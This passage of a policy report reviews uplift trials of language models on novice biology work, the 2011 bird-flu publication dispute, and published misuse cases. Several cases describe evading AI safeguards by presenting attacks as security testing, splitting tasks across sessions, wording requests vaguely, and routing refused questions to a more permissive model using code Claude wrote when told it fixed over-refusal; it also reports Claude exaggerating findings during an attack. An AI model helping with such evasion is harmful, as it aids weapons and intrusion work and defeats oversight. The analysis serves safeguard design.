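Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge novices could get from the models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and used eight sets of problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus language models. The other 47, who could program, worked on coding and long design tasks. Most of them did one task under one condition, and the most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

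| Average score | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| The coding task with the largest difference | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4. Novices with models outscored the experts on the VCT and the pathogen test, but not on a similar test of molecular biology. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so participants weren't getting all they could from them.

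The long design task was the only one of the eight sets where models didn't help. Everyone received the published paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues think this left the models little to add. If they're right, part of the models' value on the other sets came from finding the right source. But the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused, so this result is weak evidence.

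Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. They used language models and other automated methods to classify mostly free-text responses, so anyone who met a refusal without mentioning it could count as having had no trouble. Exam-style questions are also less likely to trigger refusals than an open request for help with a weapon. And the study barely tested Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with them.

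Participants' opinions about what helped don't match the measurements. Asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% chose conceptual explanations, the most popular answer, and 12% chose error detection. But access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points and had no significant effect on independent explanation or research. Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may account for more of the improvement. The 37-point estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67 points, but it is consistent with troubleshooting being more useful than explanation.

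### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked four hours a day. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assigned participants to groups at random. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

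The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, textbooks and video sites. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers set goals but provided no protocols and no teaching except on safety. Participants had to work out which materials they needed.

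The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core series, which models building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used unrelated materials for each task, so the products didn't fit together.

| Outcome | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
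| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.759). For growing cells, the difference narrowly missed significance among all participants (*p* = 0.059) and reached it among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (*p* = 0.025). The researchers didn't adjust for testing several tasks, so one significant result in a subgroup is modest evidence. There were other signs that models helped. The group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance (0.74) to more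 than a doubling (2.62).

The trial was too small for such low completion rates. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses some confidence that there was no large effect. That is a fair reading, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

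The result still surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters asked to predict it. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, also reports that if a future repeat found fivefold uplift, forecasters would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

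### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges the view, which some people took from the trial, that novices mainly lack hands-on skill. This analysis by SecureBio and RAND draws on the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. It looks at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable way to join them. These choices need no manual skill, and a good model should be able to help with them.

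Many of the 56 people in the group with models who requested the right materials also requested wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 used both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, finished the task. The original analysis compared the 12 with all 56, which implied a success rate of 21% and made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

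The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so correct advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. But the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better.

For a policy that sets its threshold at written steps, the accuracy of those steps matters more than the headline result. In mid-2025, the full protocols that novices got from models often didn't work. As models become more accurate, the same level of detail becomes more useful, even if the developer doesn't change the rule.

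Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter a determined user better than a refusal, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere. A developer that deliberately gave such answers would also mislead honest students and researchers, who would have no way of knowing the answers were wrong.

### Why computer and laboratory results differ

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so newer models don't explain the gap. One reason for the gap is that the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at several tasks in a row. If a novice has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks and a model raises each chance to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. In a group of 77, that means about five more people. The trial had almost a two-in-three chance of missing an effect of roughly that size.

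Another reason is that novices can't always use the help models offer. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know which details of a failure matter. In the laboratory, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown a problem they couldn't describe. Heavier users of models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text conveys poorly. METR notes that a trial measures people's skill with a model as well as the model's ability, so its result could underestimate what practised users would achieve.

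Developer and government trials show a similar divide. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. In 2024, by contrast, the company found no uplift in a laboratory pilot with eight people. All eight did surprisingly well, even those without Claude, which is slight evidence against the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge stops beginners, though the protocols were fairly basic.

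The UK's AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This finding concerns uplift in writing protocols, the step that written thresholds most clearly cover, rather than in carrying them out.

### Which step on the scale matters most

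The skills called "tacit knowledge" vary widely in difficulty. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues, estimates how long each skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
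| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that society shouldn't rely on inexperience as a defence, because many people can learn the basic skills quickly. The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher, but only one in 15 completed the core tasks. Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, which is a stronger claim. The trial's result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim about novices, though the trial wasn't designed to measure what a few highly motivated people could do.

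General explanations are arguably harmless because people can already get them elsewhere. The internet group had textbooks, journals and videos, and few of its members finished. A model that only explains how something works would probably add little to those sources, which supports OpenAI's decision to set its general threshold above explanation. But explanations may make later answers more useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. A novice who starts with permitted explanations could learn to do the same.

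Troubleshooting may be the main danger because it is the hardest help to get without a model. A published paper may contain a protocol, but it won't explain why a particular person's attempt failed. Models outperform most virologists at this kind of question, and people take years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. However, the models in the laboratory trial were free to troubleshoot, and participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet the overall effect was not significant. Wrong advice and poor questions may explain that, in which case better models would make troubleshooting more dangerous.

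Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested each level of detail separately. They gave participants either no model or one that could provide anything from a description to troubleshooting. To find where the danger begins, researchers would need to give one group only explanations, a second explanations and protocols, and a third troubleshooting help as well. Until then, where to place a threshold between explanation and protocol depends more on judgment than on measured uplift.

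If troubleshooting does matter most, counting steps and quantities is a poor way to limit it, because advice that fixes a failed attempt may contain neither. OpenAI's internal policy lists troubleshooting among the kinds of help that can lower a barrier, but much of the laboratory help a novice needs is ordinary. Cells die for the same reasons in a student's vaccine project as in a dangerous one, so a model that refused to discuss dying cells would turn away many students. Questions about failures tell a monitor more than questions about how cells grow, because someone who asks why an attempt failed reveals that they are doing the work.

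## Recorded cases, from the 2011 bird flu papers to 2026

The laboratory trials tested how much detailed instructions help novices, whereas in 2011 a US advisory board had to judge how much details would help experts. The board distinguished between what researchers had found and how they had done it, which is nearly the same line that AI developers draw now, but it abandoned that distinction within four months.

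### The bird flu papers

Two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team sent its paper to *Nature*. According to Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014), the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and the government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Ehrlich, a retired judge, sat on the board.

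In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the "methodological and other details that could enable replication" (NIH, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011). The advice was not binding, but board members called it unprecedented in the life sciences. They reasoned that the conclusions alone would warn the world that H5N1 could start a pandemic, and that most of the danger lay in the details.

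The board also wanted to withhold the specific mutations, which made the line harder to defend. A list of mutations is a finding, and health officials who monitor wild viruses could use it to recognise a dangerous one. Someone trying to make such a virus would want the same list. The officials needed the mutations themselves, so no summary could serve them without revealing the list.

The government therefore promised to arrange secure access for people with a legitimate need, and the journals agreed to consider publishing shortened papers only if it did. Nobody managed to set this up. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva in February 2012 to look for a solution. In their report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they asked who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, and how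 readers around the world would keep the details confidential. The group concluded that shortened papers were not workable because health officials needed the information urgently. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the authors had removed, because the methods were not new.

Restricting the papers also had a legal side effect. WUTC (2012), a public radio station, reported that research loses an exemption from export controls once its authors agree to limit access. When the board met again in March, foreign experts needed special licences from the US and Dutch governments to read the new drafts. They saw the drafts only on paper and had to return the copies.

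At that meeting the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority's first reason, in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), was that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term. One author had explained that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority also had new evidence that the mutations could help with monitoring, and feared that other countries, some of which had supplied the virus samples, would cooperate less if the United States held back health information.

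The six dissenters read the same manuscript and found Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help much, since wild viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow. Two of the 18 voters picked at random would have agreed about Fouchier's paper only 53% of the time. These specialists had, by Ehrlich's account, spent hundreds of hours on the question with the board's working group. A classifier has to decide a comparable question in seconds, usually with less information about the reader.

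Michael Osterholm, one of the six and the director of CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre, accused the board of having "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. NIH replied that the meeting's agenda was designed for the most rigorous scientific review. Both papers were published in full in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

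Later that year the board tried to write down when research on such viruses should not circulate openly. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four attributes:

- The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Misuse would take little or no further information, and only expertise and materials that are easy to obtain.

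The last attribute is the closest to a specificity threshold, and it depends on what readers already know as well as what the paper contains. A study could cross the board's threshold without having all four attributes, and one might be decisive. The board conceded that these assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

The majority and the dissenters agreed that the government needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. In November 2012 the choice was still between open publication and heavy restriction, such as classifying the work. AI developers have an advantage because a model can give a verified virologist an answer without giving it to everyone else. Their verification programmes are an attempt at the middle option the board never got, although a developer can't stop the virologist from passing the answer on.

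The board's task was also easier in one respect, because it had two complete manuscripts with named authors, whereas a model has only the part of a project that its user chooses to reveal.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US Army soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself, and seven people nearby had minor injuries. Las Vegas police reported that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

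Police said Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Some of the questions were about how to set off explosives, which is close to where any policy would draw the line. Others were ordinary, since many people want to know about fireworks laws shortly before New Year, and hunters and target shooters look up the speed of ammunition. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

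A stricter limit on detail might have blocked answers to Livelsberger's questions about setting off explosives. It would have had little effect on his questions about the law or ammunition, which have short factual answers that OpenAI has little reason to withhold. OpenAI described the answers as public information, so he could probably have found them with a search engine too. The police account doesn't establish how much difference ChatGPT made.

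The questions looked more worrying together than apart, so a stateful safeguard would have had a better chance than a stateless one. But a person who asks about explosives, ammunition and fireworks may only be planning a trip to a shooting range, and a provider that reported every such user to the police would report many innocent people. An identity check would have achieved less, because Livelsberger had a real name to give and a job that would have made an interest in explosives seem normal.

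### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a handful of decision points.

The attackers presented the operation as legitimate security testing and divided it into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Of the recorded cases, this one most resembles the experiments with split requests, except that an agent carried out the pieces instead of describing them. A limit on written detail would have made little difference, because the group wanted access to computers and stolen data and had little need for an explanation of how Claude got them.

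Anthropic said that the group's sustained activity eventually exposed it, though only after the campaign had begun. Account history therefore mattered more than the content of any single request. Proof of authorisation might have mattered even more, since the group made its tasks acceptable by falsely claiming to be doing legitimate testing.

Some security researchers were sceptical of the report, objecting that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account or look for the same attackers, and that the attack had relied largely on familiar tools. Anthropic said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, which slowed the group down.

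By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download software that organises a model's work in much the same way. The newer cases also show how identity checks can fail. One criminal group stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account behind the requests belonged to a victim. An attacker connected with the same group claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts credit for finding vulnerabilities as one kind of evidence from testing firms that apply for looser limits, but this attacker's claim suggests that such credit doesn't rule out crime.

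### Five cases of possible biological weapons research

Anthropic published five biology cases in the same September report. It believed it was the first private company to release evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and all of them had hidden their location to use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

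| Research | What the safeguards did | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later edited write-ups of the research |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | Planning, data analysis and editing, all from older or smaller models |
| Studying how pox viruses disable immune defences | Allowed it | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour |
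| Cataloguing and improving molecules from venom | Largely allowed it, by design | Helped build the catalogue and a system for designing new molecules |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it, by design | Helped with the research and wrote vague progress reports |

McPhillips reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the company had blocked multiple accounts. "Blocked accounts" is more exact than the headline's "blocked possible attempts", because in the last three cases Claude had done much of the work before Anthropic acted.

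In May 2026 a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application involving chikungunya, and it appears to have blocked every related exchange. Anthropic still investigated, because the researchers appeared to be civilians but the work was to take place at a military institute. The investigation led to a platform that resold model access to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no records of its customers' requests.

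A sharper threshold would not have helped here, since Claude had already refused. The platform's developers got around the refusals by sending sensitive questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers described it as a remedy for over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus mainly in terms of functions it had lost. The classifier worked very well for detection, since one blocked request exposed a whole network. It also kept Claude out of the most sensitive work, but it didn't stop the scientists from doing that work.

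The second case, like the 2011 papers, concerns bird flu. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning to introduce mutations linked to mammals and to airborne spread. The research group probably had samples of the virus. Because classifiers protected the stronger models, all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical.

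In SecureBio's BioTIER test, both models refused fewer than half of the restricted prompts, while Anthropic's strictest models refused nearly all of them. This is the case in which stricter limits would most clearly have changed what Claude did. Anthropic could have set those limits by extending its existing protections to the weaker models, without rewording any rule. The researcher's loss is less certain. Anthropic based its estimate of limited uplift on its own reading of the conversations, and clerical help still saves a working scientist time.

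**Pox viruses.** The third case came from an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 write a grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses and statistical plan. The stated aim was to show that removing a certain gene weakens the virus, and Anthropic says this is why the work was not blocked. But knowing which gene disables an immune defence is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that effect.

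A design with doses is almost as detailed as a protocol. A rule that allowed nothing more detailed than an explanation, whatever the purpose, would probably have blocked this application. It would also have blocked applications from scientists who weaken viruses to make vaccines. Since August, Anthropic has sent Fable 5's restricted biology questions to Opus 5, the model involved in this case. That switch gives less protection than a refusal when Opus 5 can write the whole application itself.

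**Venoms and toxins.** The last two cases fell outside the classifier's purpose. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from learning to make known weapons capable of catastrophe, while these researchers were designing new compounds that don't spread from person to person. The venom project's stated aims were medical and included new painkillers and antidepressants, but its catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. Anthropic notes that toxins of this class are subject to export controls and that international assessments have raised concerns about work on them in the researcher's country.

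In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. Under a rule that counts technical details, vaguer reports would rate as safer, even though the vagueness was one of the warning signs. A person who read the reports alongside the research could notice the difference, which a classifier that read only the reports would miss.

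Anthropic banned the accounts in both projects for breaking its rules on supported regions. It could have restricted toxins as a subject, but that would also have stopped the work on painkillers.

### What Anthropic doesn't know

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists, and left out the techniques. It presents the cases as evidence that institutions linked to certain states evade its controls to do dual-use research, and says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

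The scientists may not know the purpose of their research either. Anthropic compares them with employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In that case, a rule based on the user's purpose would fail even if every user answered honestly.

Outside assessments support the general worry more than they support a particular reading of the five cases. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites in explaining Fable 5's biology block, the US intelligence agencies consider it likely that several states have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That makes a military institute's interest in chikungunya more worrying, but it doesn't show what this institute was doing. Without names or techniques, independent biologists can't judge whether an experiment made more sense as vaccine research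 or as weapons research. Wintermute and colleagues' tests do support the point about vague wording, because the agents they tested usually refused fewer tasks with a concealed hazard than routine tasks.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes, combined with filters for the most dangerous content and retained records. The company runs such a programme, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The cases do support part of it. In the last three, the content of the requests wasn't enough to distinguish medical work from weapons work, and locations, affiliations and shared accounts raised suspicion. But the scientists in the second case had the backing of a credible institution. A real institution with qualified staff can still have a government that wants a weapon, so a trusted-user programme also has to judge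 the institution and the state, as Anthropic already does for some cybersecurity applicants.

### Weapons work divided between sessions

None of the five biology cases clearly involves incremental extraction. The same Anthropic report describes a much clearer case involving conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude as a team to develop software for guided rockets and missiles. Its members concealed what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. The safeguards blocked many of their requests and missed others.

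The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help find out why. Read alongside the earlier sessions, that question would have been hard to misread. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that it could run without Claude, so the ban came too late for at least part of the project. A stateful safeguard has to act before the user has enough to continue alone.

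In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy dual-use goods through intermediaries, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The manager asked for routine material such as price enquiries, tender documents and supplier lists. Anthropic calls the requests individually mundane, and they contained too little hazardous technical detail for a specificity threshold to catch. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. A monitor that connected the briefings with the requests could have recognised the purpose of both.

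### The cases nobody publishes

Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and they publish only some of that. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel, and cautions that they are not typical. Counting published cases therefore doesn't show how common misuse is or how often safeguards fail.

The biology cases are a particularly skewed sample because every user had to get around a regional restriction, which left evidence. If a scientist in a permitted country had built the same venom catalogue from an ordinary account, they would have broken no regional rule, and the classifier would have allowed the work by design. Anthropic might never have looked at the account.

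People who collect what they need through permitted answers are even less likely to appear in such a report. Their requests don't trigger classifiers, and if they use several accounts or a service that keeps no records, an investigator may be unable to connect the requests. A lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence of whether incremental extraction in biology is rare or common, since there would also be no cases if nobody were trying.

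Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This systematic search is a better guide than hand-picked cases, but it covers only users whom Anthropic could already link to those institutions, and the company doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts worried it.

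The Las Vegas case, by contrast, became public because police found the questions when they examined what Livelsberger had left behind. The record therefore doesn't depend on what OpenAI had noticed. Such investigations can find misuse that developers miss, but they begin only after someone has done harm or come close to it.
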